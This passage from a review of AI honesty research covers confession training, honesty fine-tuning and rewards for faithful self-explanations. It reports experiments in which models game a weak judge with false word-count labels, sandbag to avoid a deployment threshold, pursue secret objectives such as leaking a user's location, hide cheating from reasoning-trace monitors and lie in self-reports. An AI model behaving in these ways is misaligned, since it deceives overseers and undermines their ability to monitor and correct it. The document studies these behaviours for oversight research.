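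4. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied. It then analyses whether the answer satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
5. A judge model scores the report on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well the report covers the uncertainties.
6. Training applies this score to the report alone, so nothing in the report can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

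A model that cheats on a test and admits it therefore keeps whatever the cheating earned and receives a second reward for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in without penalty. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers used the confession step 25% of the time, and when they did, they trained the model on its report instead of on the task.

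The judge model has no answer key, so it has to assess the evidence in the report. If developers knew for certain which answers broke the rules, they could penalise those answers directly and would have less need for a report.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on unfamiliar datasets designed to make models cheat, invent facts or break instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to report it in 4.4% of all responses. If it had broken instructions in 40% of its responses, for example, it would have left 11% of those violations unreported. Almost all of these failures to report came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. The reports also worked when the model answered without writing a reasoning trace.

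### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

A model that can fool the judge of its answers can presumably also fool the judge of its self-reports. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that reporting honestly can still be the better strategy for the model.

They imagine a programming task so hard that a real attempt passes 10% of the time, while an attempt to trick the judge works 50% of the time. A model that maximises its reward will try the trick. When asked for a report, it can admit the trick or claim to have solved the problem. If the false claim also fools the judge 50% of the time, admitting the trick is the better choice when the judge confirms honest reports more often than that. The difficulty of the original task no longer matters, because the model can show how it tricked the judge without being able to solve the problem.

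The argument depends on several premises:

- The report does not affect the reward for the answer. Otherwise the model might lose more by an admission than it gained.
- The model has evidence of what it did wrong. Barak and colleagues expect this to be most reliable for deliberate and blatant violations.
- The judge can confirm a specific admission more easily than it could search the whole answer for faults.
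- False reports fool the judge less often than honest reports satisfy it.
- Training finds the behaviour that earns the most.

The 50% threshold comes from the assumption about how often false reports are rewarded. If h is the chance that the judge rewards an honest report and f is the chance that it rewards a false one, honesty brings more reward on average only when h is greater than f. If the judge rewarded 90% of false reports, it would have to reward more than 90% of honest ones.

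The premise about evidence doesn't hold when the model is confused. For example, a model that miscounts its words without noticing doesn't know there is an error to admit, so its false report is a confabulation rather than a lie.

The premise about false reports is harder to guarantee, because the most useful lie is usually that nothing went wrong. The judge cannot reject every such report, since models that behaved well will also write them. In the earlier example of messages hidden in cat pictures, the judge could not tell a false denial from a true one, so it would have to reward both. An admission backed by proof would at best get the same reward. Developers could instead reward proven admissions more than denials. Because the report is rewarded separately from the task, the model would get no direct credit for hiding messages just to admit to them.

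*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critical comment on the January post, makes a similar objection. Its title is the claim it disputes. According to the comment, that claim is probably true of current models but unlikely to hold for much longer. A report that an answer is fine, or has only trivial faults, is as hard to check as the answer itself. According to the comment, confession training should be useful while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. The human simulator from the previous section would be very good at predicting this.

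### Training against a judge that cannot count

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model against a judge that was easy to fool. The task was to write text with sentences of set lengths, such as a letter from a famous chef that alternates between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The same weak model judged both the answers and the reports, and it was bad at counting. The model in training learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted these labels as correct.

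As training went on, the answers scored higher with the weak judge and lower with a stronger evaluator. The weak judge caught about half of the bad answers at the start and fewer as the trick spread. Meanwhile, the reports improved until the model was admitting nearly 100% of the failures. Its reports were also accurate for answers that had met the requirement, so it was not confessing every time. Barak and colleagues think the difference arose because even a poor judge can verify a miscount once a report points it out.

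The chef's letter also shows that a report may reveal little about reasons. In the reasoning trace, the model writes that exact counts are hard to ensure and decides to approximate. In the published version of its report, which OpenAI paraphrased and shortened, the model writes that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words and mentions the labels as part of a failed attempt. OpenAI presents this as an admission of the trick. An overseer would learn from the report that the letter broke the rule, but not that the labels could mislead a judge or whether the model wrote them for that purpose.

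### Reports before and after training

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. Each test looked for one kind of bad behaviour. A separate judge sorted the reports by whether they named that behaviour as the cause of a failure, mentioned it without calling it a failure, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out or denied it.

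Training made the model much more likely to name the bad behaviour as the cause of a failure when the behaviour had occurred. Before training, the model had often been unsure whether it had happened. Training changed little when the behaviour had not occurred, because the untrained model already tended to deny it correctly or not mention it.

In the test for deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. Its reports appeared to get worse after training, with fewer counting as full admissions. Barak and colleagues read the reports and found that most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid crossing the 50% limit.

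They reasonably treat this as less serious than a denial. For informed oversight, though, the motive is the important part of the report. An overseer who reads only that some answers were wrong might conclude that the model couldn't get them right, which is the false impression sandbagging creates.

### More honest or more thorough

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether confession training had made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already reported its violations fairly well without the training, and the tests gave it reasons to misbehave in its answer but no clear reason to lie about this afterwards. OpenAI had analysed inaccurate reports from the trained model and found no intentional omissions, and Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model. Gabriel Wu, an OpenAI researcher, replied that OpenAI had found none there either. Since the untrained model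 had shown no intentional omissions for training to remove, Marks concluded that the trained model was probably just writing more thorough reports.

Barak agreed that the tests were not designed to provoke dishonest reports and that the untrained model did well on them. But Barak saw a real improvement in the reports' quality and precision. Barak was more interested in training at a larger scale, which would show whether the method worked, than in deliberately creating dishonest reports to correct.

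Marks at first suspected that the model was only learning how the training judge scored ambiguous cases. Wu replied that the tests used a different judge with different instructions. The training judge rated a report's general accuracy, while the test judge decided whether the report described one particular kind of bad behaviour. Marks then dropped this explanation, although Wu thought a weaker version might be true. The training judge seemed to give longer reports higher scores, and a longer report contains more sentences that the test judge could count as an admission. If so, reports of violations that never occurred should also become more common, and on some tests they did, slightly.

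Wu considered the word-count experiment better evidence of improved honesty. The model learned to mislead the judge without being instructed to, yet its reports still became more accurate. But the researchers had not run the same task training without the reward for reports, so it is unclear how much of the improvement that reward caused. Barak expected that accuracy would have stayed flat without it. Marks thought accuracy might have risen anyway, because in unpublished experiments on coding tasks, learning to cheat had not seemed to make models worse at identifying cheating.

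An independent replication with the much smaller model Qwen3-8B supports the view that carelessness explains many inaccurate reports. It used a similar word-count task with a weak judge for the answers, and the model fooled this judge slightly more often as training went on. A program that counted the words scored the reports, whereas OpenAI's experiment used the weak judge for this too. The reports became more accurate over 100 training steps, and they remained accurate when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers or warned that failed answers would count against the model. When the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance whatever the truth, only about 3% of its reports on failed answers were honest. In a separate test of models without confession training, requiring them to number every word before writing the report eliminated most of the inaccurate reports.

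A thorough report is useful to an overseer whatever made it thorough, and Wu argued that trying harder to find the truth comes close to being more honest. But thoroughness would not help if a model had found the fault and had a reason to hide it. To measure how training affects such a model, researchers need a setting in which the untrained model lies in its reports.

### Training a model to admit its mistakes

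Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, created such a setting. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a hidden objective, with strict instructions to keep the objective secret. In one task, the model had to book conference visitors only on American Airlines flights, although other flights were much cheaper. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address. In two more, it acted as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address or send a suspicious link.

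Before these tests, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model gave a correct answer in half of them and a wrong answer in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied truthfully. None of the conversations involved a hidden objective or an instruction to conceal anything.

The model's honesty nevertheless carried over to the hidden objectives. When interrogated directly, the original model always denied having one. The fine-tuned model admitted it so reliably that the F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98. A score of 1 would mean that interrogation detected every hidden objective with no false positives. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. On three of the four tasks,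 this share stayed the same when the researchers also gave the model an innocent objective to offer as a cover story. Fine-tuning did not change how successfully the model pursued its hidden objectives.

The model had to be trained to give the wrong answers as well as to admit them. When Li and colleagues kept the wrong answers in the text but trained the model only on its admissions, it no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives. Marks interprets this as a general requirement of the method. The original model was already honest about such mistakes, so training on the admissions alone had no dishonesty to correct. Training it to give false answers made it less truthful when questioned about them, and training on the admissions then corrected this.

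A further experiment separated what is true from what the model believes, using very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. Most of the improvement in honesty disappeared when the researchers trained the model to call that answer false, which it was, but much of it returned when they trained the model to call the answer true, as it apparently believed. A judge model that checks reports against the facts could therefore teach something other than honesty whenever the model being trained is sincerely mistaken.

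One weakness of the study is that both the hidden objective and the order to conceal it came from the system prompt, so a model that merely became less obedient to system prompts would also look more honest. After fine-tuning, the model followed system instructions that conflicted with the user's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think the drop in obedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. They also caution that a model might be less able to describe an objective it acquired in training than one it can read in its prompt.

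Teaching a model to give wrong answers can hurt its performance on other tasks. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks once they prompted the model to reason step by step. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, a follow-up from spring 2026, tested the same model on simple factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right, and it got 43% wrong. They tried to fix this by replacing the invented wrong answers with mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes on its own. A version trained on these mistakes got 11% of the questions wrong, compared with 48% for a matched version trained on invented ones and 9% for the original model on a repeat test.

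However, the repaired version was much less honest in new situations. In one test, the prompt told each model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it. Each model's score was the rate at which it admitted wrong answers minus the rate at which it disowned correct ones. The version trained on invented mistakes scored 48 points, while the version trained on its own mistakes scored 5, about the same as the original model. Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap and found support for neither. They call the project a negative result and consider the original method suitable for auditing but not for a model that people will use. Developers could still apply it to a copy of the model that only writes reports. Li and colleagues tried this, and the copy detected hidden objectives almost as well but recovered fewer details and was more easily misled by the cover stories.

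### A channel reserved for honesty

Confession training might also work by giving the model a separate kind of output in which it never has a reason to lie. Reasoning traces are a partial precedent. Models often write openly in them about cheating, even when they hide it in their answers, probably because training has not rewarded them for concealing it in the traces.

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea in November 2025 in a wider comparison of honesty techniques. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, they used 32 models that were dishonest in different ways. The best method was to fine-tune models to respond honestly to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception. This raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar settings, three of which involved models that researchers had trained to lie. Adding certain prompts raised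 it to 65%.

To create an honest-only channel, the researchers trained models to answer truthfully inside special tags. They tried giving the tagged text a distinctive style. They also tried training the model to lie in its ordinary answers to the same questions it answered honestly inside the tags, so that it would learn to treat the two differently. None of these methods did better than training the model to be more honest in general and adding the tags when asking a question. Models also lied inside the tags about the same facts they lied about elsewhere.

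Marks, whose group did this work, still thinks such a channel should be possible, and that OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning on a frontier model might help create one. Barak is cautiously optimistic because of the OpenAI results, but agrees that the idea needs more work. To test, at least imperfectly, whether confession training has created such a channel, Marks suggested requesting the same report through an ordinary question from the user. If the special format has created a separate channel, reports given in answer to the ordinary question should be less honest.

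An honesty rate of 52% is also hard to interpret for models that researchers have trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that researchers often cannot verify that such models believe the opposite of what they say. If training on a falsehood has changed what a model believes, its answer is a mistake, and making the model more honest would not correct it. Cooney and colleagues instead built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs could be verified from their reasoning traces.

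*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the honest reporter from the rest of the model more completely. The reporter exists only in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its task and on when they want a report. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model does the task, whereas confession training and Li and colleagues' method adjust weights that the model uses for both the task and the report. Further training on tasks could still change how the reporter behaves, because the reporter also depends on the main model's weights.

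### Self-reports compared with reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are the main alternative to self-reports as a source of information about what a model did, and Barak and colleagues consider the two complementary. A trace can show how the model reached an answer, and it may reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. A report has a fixed structure, so a model might report honestly on everything developers asked and still leave out something they had not anticipated, such as the third offence for which Taylor and colleagues wanted a report format. But reports could remain useful if future models reason in ways people cannot read.

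In an early comparison in the January post, the researchers gave a monitor (a model that looks for particular features of another model's behaviour) the reasoning trace, the report or both. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the report than with the trace, but in some cases adding the report or using it instead of the trace improved the score. Several of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, whereas OpenAI had trained the reports to reveal broken instructions. Barak and colleagues therefore expected reports to do better in tests of cheating, which this comparison did not include.

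A model reporting on its own answer may also have an advantage over an outside monitor, because it has the same weights that produced the answer and can use the activations from that work as well as the visible text. Barak and colleagues had not yet measured whether this helps. They suggested comparing a model's reports on its own answers with its reports on another model's answers.

As with the split-reward design, sharing weights means that training on the answers may change the reports. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to cheat to succeed at a task. Researchers penalised any mention in its final output of reading the test's code. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, the share of reasoning traces that revealed this fell from about 80% to about 10%, while the model still succeeded more than 95% of the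 time. A confession is partly protected from this effect because it earns its own reward for honesty.

### Later trials and the use of reports in training

Because the judge needs no answer key, Barak and colleagues hoped to request reports in all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning environments, and to increase the computing power used for honesty training along with that used for the tasks. OpenAI had described the original experiment as a proof of concept with relatively little computation and data, and neither post reports that a released model was trained this way.

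In a later OpenAI trial, described in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool during the task whenever they covertly did something wrong, instead of waiting to be asked. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the rate of successful attacks that went undetected from 56% to 6%. Across 15 unfamiliar environments, the method did better than monitors of similar capability that saw only the agent's behaviour. Agents trained on misbehaviour that the researchers had instructed also reported misbehaviour that nobody had instructed, which answers part of the concern about Li and colleagues' prompted objectives.

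Developers who learn about misbehaviour from a report will want to stop it, but if they penalise what the model admits, they remove its incentive to report honestly. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training would favour both models that behave well and models that misbehave and hide it. OpenAI therefore describes confessions as a way to monitor and diagnose misbehaviour rather than prevent it.

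*Fixed or just hidden?* (November 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine a compromise in which developers penalise cheating that a monitor detects and reward the agent for honestly reporting that a programming task is unsolvable. Passing the tests earns the agent a reward of 1, and an honest report earns r. Unlike a confession, the report replaces the answer, so the agent has to choose between reporting and cheating.

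Suppose the monitor detects concealed cheating 20% of the time and detected cheating earns nothing. Cheating then earns 0.8 on average, so r has to be higher, say 0.85. But if developers never check the reports, the agent can also earn 0.85 by calling a solvable task unsolvable. That is more than it would expect from an honest attempt at any task it solves less than 85% of the time. If developers check half of the reports and give nothing for false ones, a false report earns only 0.425 on average. The outcome can also depend on whether developers start rewarding reports before or after they start penalizing cheating, presumably because an agent that has already learned to conceal its cheating has less to gain from reporting.

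## Rewarding explanations that name what changed the decision

A judge model that grades a self-report usually has to rely on the evidence it is given. Developers have a better check for claims about what changed a model's answer. If the model says that a certain word in the question did, they can remove the word and ask again. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used this check as a training signal.

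### Why there is no fixed answer key

A factor that changes one model's decision may not affect another's. In an example from Cheah and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B were given a text about a fashion model posing as a soccer player and asked whether she was doing a photo shoot. Both answered yes. When the researchers added the word "smilingly" to the question, Qwen switched to "maybe" but Llama still answered yes. A faithful explanation of Qwen's new answer should therefore mention the smiling, which doesn't have to be mentioned in an explanation of Llama's.

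People can't write the correct explanations in advance, because they depend on how each model behaves. Training on explanations written by people would only make the model's explanations more plausible. The training signal has to come from the model's decisions, which may change during training.

### Rewarding a mention only when the factor mattered

Cheah and colleagues trained both models with the following procedure:

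1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers insert a random word or add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model answers again.
3. If the two answers differ, the insertion counts as influential.
4. The model sees the altered question together with its second answer, and explains that answer.
5. A program searches the explanation for the inserted word or the source of the hint.
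6. The explanation earns 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or omits one that had no influence. Otherwise it earns 0.

In the earlier example, the word "secretly" changed the model's answer about why Jordan stayed late from wanting to help to wanting to take credit. An explanation that cites the secrecy would earn 1, and one that cites only Jordan's ambition would earn 0. If the word had not changed the answer, the rewards would be reversed.

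As in the split-reward design, the reward trains only the explanation. It doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. Half of the insertions in the training data were influential, so a model that always mentions them, or never does, gets an average reward of 0.5.

The table shows Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether something influenced the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. The familiar questions were held out from the two datasets used in training, and the unfamiliar questions came from two other datasets.

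| Model and insertion | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama3.1-8B, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training clearly worked on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the highest of the four scores is 0.691, which the paper's abstract highlights. The other three are much lower, and the two for random words are close to zero.

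### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They concluded that this taught the models to detect influences but not to disclose them. When asked to explain an answer, the fine-tuned models often gave generic statements, such as that the word had not affected the decision.

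The detection scores for hints differ between the paper's text and its appendix. The text gives 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen under both training methods, but the appendix gives those scores only for reinforcement learning and lists 0.271 and 0.592 for supervised training. Llama's 0.271 may itself be a labelling error. As printed, Llama did far better on whichever kind of insertion it had not trained on, and swapping the two labels would give it 0.667 on random words and 0.623 on hints. Qwen's scores of 0.552 and 0.592 have no such problem, so the claim about detection is well supported for Qwen and probably true of Llama. On unfamiliar questions, no supervised model scored above 0.14.

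Supervised training helps explain the gap between detection and disclosure. It rewarded a one-word answer and did not encourage the models to change their explanations. An overseer could ask such a model directly whether a word had mattered, but would first have to suspect that word.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with more realistic material. They searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and had an AI agent investigate the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code actually returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b".

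The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 yes-or-no questions about whether such an edit would change its behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both improved on new conversations, conversations from a different source, and planted hints, which the training had not included. On the conversations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same transcripts.

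Training the models to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at identifying when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one's did not improve. When users had stated an opinion, the smaller model cited that opinion as an influence in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. The trained models' explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

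Karvonen and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data about the first. It predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did, so they found no evidence that the first model had privileged access to its own decision-making. The training may simply have taught both models what usually influences the first model's decisions.

### How much of the improvement is real

The hints in Cheah and colleagues' experiment always point to a wrong answer, and the model can see its answer before it writes its explanation. It could therefore mention the hint whenever its answer matches the hint, and usually be right. An outsider could apply the same rule without knowing how the model decided. This may partly explain why the scores were higher for hints than for random words.

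The shortcut would not work in Karvonen and colleagues' hint tests, because the model's answer agreed with the hint in every case. Their trained Qwen3-8B identified 82% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its answer, and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. With hints on multiple-choice exam questions, it identified 83% but wrongly flagged 53% of the others. Models can therefore learn more than the shortcut, although less reliably for some hints.

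Another weakness is that Cheah and colleagues' program only looks for certain words. Their examples show what this can reward:

- A colleague's hint changed Qwen's answer about a cyclist. The trained model explained the new answer without reference to the hint, then added "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned full reward, though it doesn't say that the hint changed anything.
- The word "tutorially" led Llama to answer that Remy would want to make sure some directions were accurate. Its explanation was that Remy would not worry about whether they were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This contradicts the answer, but it contains the word and earned full reward.
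- The word "educated" changed Qwen's answer about a group of people. The trained model explained that the text gave no information about their "education level". This identifies the right factor but earned nothing.

Training also shortened the explanations, especially when the model left out the insertion. A short explanation is less likely to mention a word by accident, so keeping it short is a safe way to earn the reward. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that shorter explanations may deprive human overseers of useful context. They found no sign that the models were copying long stretches of the question to guarantee a match.

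The paper reports one sign that the models had learned a general rule about disclosure. Its main text says Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on random words, which share no fixed phrase that a model could memorise. But the appendix gives that score as 0.057, barely above the 0.038 from before training. There, 0.178 is the score on random words after training on hints, compared with 0.048 for the untrained model. Qwen showed almost no transfer on familiar questions in either direction. The evidence for a general rule is therefore weak, and the argument about memorised phrases does not fit the results, because it relies on training with random words, while the transfer occurred after training on hints.

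Another problem is that the labels marking which insertions were influential came from the models before training. If training changes a model's decisions, the reward may require it to mention a word that no longer affects them. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much the decisions changed, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions shifting towards the old labels.

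Training on outdated labels can still produce explanations that match a model's current decisions. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a certain part of the prompt, using labels from the original model. They also penalised changes in its other behaviour. Its decisions still shifted slightly. Where the old and new decisions called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new decision in 79% of cases for hints on exam questions, 82% for judgements about personal conflicts and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

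Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one prompt to another to see which ones affected the answer and which affected the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. This suggests that the answer and explanation shared more of their computation in the model trained with the penalty. Shared computation is closer to faithfulness than agreement between outputs alone.

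### Other ways to build the answer key

Instead of inserting something and checking whether the answer changes, researchers can remove each word in turn and measure its effect. This is a form of feature attribution, which assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for the output. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used it to train two Tulu-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. If p(y given x) is the probability of the model's answer y to the text x, the influence of a word w is

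p(y given x) − p(y given x with w blanked out).

Suppose a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative. If blanking out "hate" lowers the probability of that answer more than blanking out any other word, "hate" counts as the correct explanation. The researchers trained models on 50,000 such examples, then blanked out whichever word the model named and checked whether its answer changed. On short social media posts, the larger model's answer changed 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% after.

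That result is better than it looks, because the explanations built from attribution passed the same test only about 30% of the time. For most posts, even the most influential word did not decide the answer alone. The skill also transferred somewhat: a model that learned to name important words in these posts improved by 7.2 points on logical inference and 4.4 on classifying news, and became better at rewriting a post to reverse its own answer. But other kinds of explanation mostly failed to transfer to new tasks, and some scores fell. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, gave little or no benefit.

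Reasoning traces need a different method, because a trace can describe an influence in many ways. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to admit when a hint had swayed them, before reinforcement learning in which the models could exploit such hints. They used a language model to rewrite traces that left out a hint's influence so that the traces stated it, then trained on the rewritten versions. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a summary for the company Scale AI, Matthew Siegel (2025) reports that this raised transparency about shortcuts from 11% to 94%. A high rate of admissions is not enough, because a model might also admit to influences that did not occur.

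One way to discourage false admissions is to reward explanations for helping a reader predict the model's other answers, as in Mayne and colleagues' test. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used another language model as the reader. This reader receives a question and the target model's reasoning trace and answer, then predicts the target model's answer to an altered question. Training reinforces traces that lead to correct predictions. When a trace leads to a wrong prediction, the target model has up to ten attempts to rewrite it, and training favours the successful version over the original.

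In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called the act minor and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is typically unacceptable but that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". From this explanation, a reader can predict that the model would answer differently if the user hadn't given an opinion.

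On logical inference questions with planted hints, the reader identified 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts's method gained 27 points on a score that combines correct detections and false alarms, compared with 5 for Turpin and colleagues' older method.

The results for ordinary related questions were much weaker. The reader's predictions improved by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this happened because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training on planted hints did not appear to help with these questions. It also helped little with hints against an answer, such as a label marking an option as incorrect. The combined score rose from 53% to 57% for such hints, but from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer.

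An explanation can also describe a general policy. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to state how it handles certain kinds of request, such as those that encourage discrimination, and rewarded it when judge models found that its responses fitted the stated rule. The researchers tested the result by having another model use the rules to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards.

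The researchers also trained the model to follow the rules in its responses. This cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful content from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Such training can make a stated rule true by changing what the model does. That is useful for safety, but it does not show why the model made its earlier decisions.

All of these methods take the truth from the model's behaviour, but they use different parts of it:

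| Method | What it treats as the truth | What the explanation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheah and colleagues | Whether an insertion changed the original model's answer | Contain the inserted word only if it did |
| Doi and colleagues | Which word's removal most lowers the probability of the answer | Name or edit that word |
| Turpin and colleagues | Whether a planted hint swayed the answer | Admit it |
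| Hase and Potts | The answer to an altered question | Let another model predict it |
| Pres and colleagues | Responses to sample requests, as judge models interpret them | State a rule that the responses fit |

### What these rewards leave out

A reward based on one insertion does not depend on anything else in the explanation. If "secretly" had not changed the answer about Jordan, any explanation that left the word out would earn full reward, even if every reason in it were invented. Half of Cheah and colleagues' training examples are like this, and in the other half, mentioning the inserted word once is enough for full reward. The method relies on honesty about the insertion spreading to the rest of the explanation, but the weak transfer between random words and hints gives little reason to expect that.

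Predicting answers to altered questions tests more of the explanation, but only for the alterations that researchers try. Pres and colleagues found that their models tended to drift towards vague rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any response, and they had to add structured questions and extra rewards to prevent this. The training requests also need to include some that the model refuses. Otherwise a vague rule scores as well as a precise one, as happened with the permissive Qwen3-8B. Behaviour too rare to appear in the training samples has no effect on the reward.

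Karvonen and colleagues' agent could search for causes that nobody had planted. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, explaining in its reasoning trace that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. As with the shoppers and their stockings, the explanation was plausible but position mattered more, which the agent found only because it tried reordering the list.

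Factors can also act together. Gemma misread the randomNum function in 87% of responses when the parameters were "max" and "min", but in 7% when only "max" remained and 17% when only "min" remained. An explanation that named the two words as separate causes would leave out that the error depended mainly on their combination.

The opposite case is harder for these tests. Suppose a bank's model rejects anyone with a certain surname and anyone from a certain district, and an applicant meets both conditions. Changing either fact alone leaves the rejection in place, so neither would appear to matter in a test that changes one factor at a time. Cheah and colleagues' reward would then penalise an explanation for mentioning either one. The reward would also treat a factor as irrelevant if that factor raised the probability of rejection from 55% to 95%, because the model would reject the applicant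 either way.

Editing the prompt can reveal only influences that pass through the prompt. In the plagiarism example, the model may have learned the copied book during training. The book would then be in the model's weights, so researchers could not delete it from the prompt to see whether the essay changes.

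## Teaching models to describe their own internal computations

Researchers can measure and alter a model's activations directly to find influences that editing the prompt would miss. This takes considerable resources and requires specialist tools, but each measurement establishes a fact about the model's computation that developers can train an explainer to state.

Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers on three kinds of measurement.

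### Features, patching and ablation

A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The activation h and the direction v are lists of numbers of the same length. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results gives the strength of the feature. If a feature is strong on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers took their features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary contains about 131,000 features per layer. Neuronpedia, a public database, has descriptions of these features that language models wrote after seeing texts where each feature was strong.

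The explainer has to receive v itself to describe a feature. A language model turns every input word into a list of numbers before its first layer, so the researchers replace one of those lists with v. The prompt might read "At layer 12, [v] encodes", and the explainer learns to continue with "city names". If the explainer's lists differ in length from v, training also fits a linear map that converts v to the right length.

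Activation patching tests whether a part of the computation affects the answer. Suppose the target model is given "Paris is the capital of" and answers "France". The researchers also run it on "Rome is the capital of" and copy the activations at one word and one block of layers into the Paris run. If the answer changes to "Italy", the activations at that place influence the answer. The explainer receives the Paris text, the copied activations and their location, and must predict whether the answer changes and, if so, to what.

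Input ablation removes part of the input, in this case a planted hint like those in the previous section. The explainer reads the question and the hint and predicts how the target would answer without the hint. The explainer receives no inserted activation for this task.

In all three tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the explainer and left the target unchanged. So even when a model "explains itself", the explainer is really a fine-tuned copy of the target. Li and Guo's team thought it more useful to explain existing models than to insist that a model explain itself in the strict sense. Because the target is unchanged, it does not get better at answering a user who asks for its reasons.

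### How well the explainers described features

The researchers trained explainers on some of Llama-3.1-8B's features and tested them on 1,550 others. GPT-4.1-mini graded how closely each description matched the one in the database, from 0 to 1. The researchers also tested the explainers on full activations, which combine many features, and on the differences between pairs of activations. Neither has a reference description, so another model used the explainer's description to predict where in a text the pattern would be strong. The score was the correlation between its predictions and the measured strengths. The table shows all scores multiplied by 100.

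| Explainer | Unseen features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
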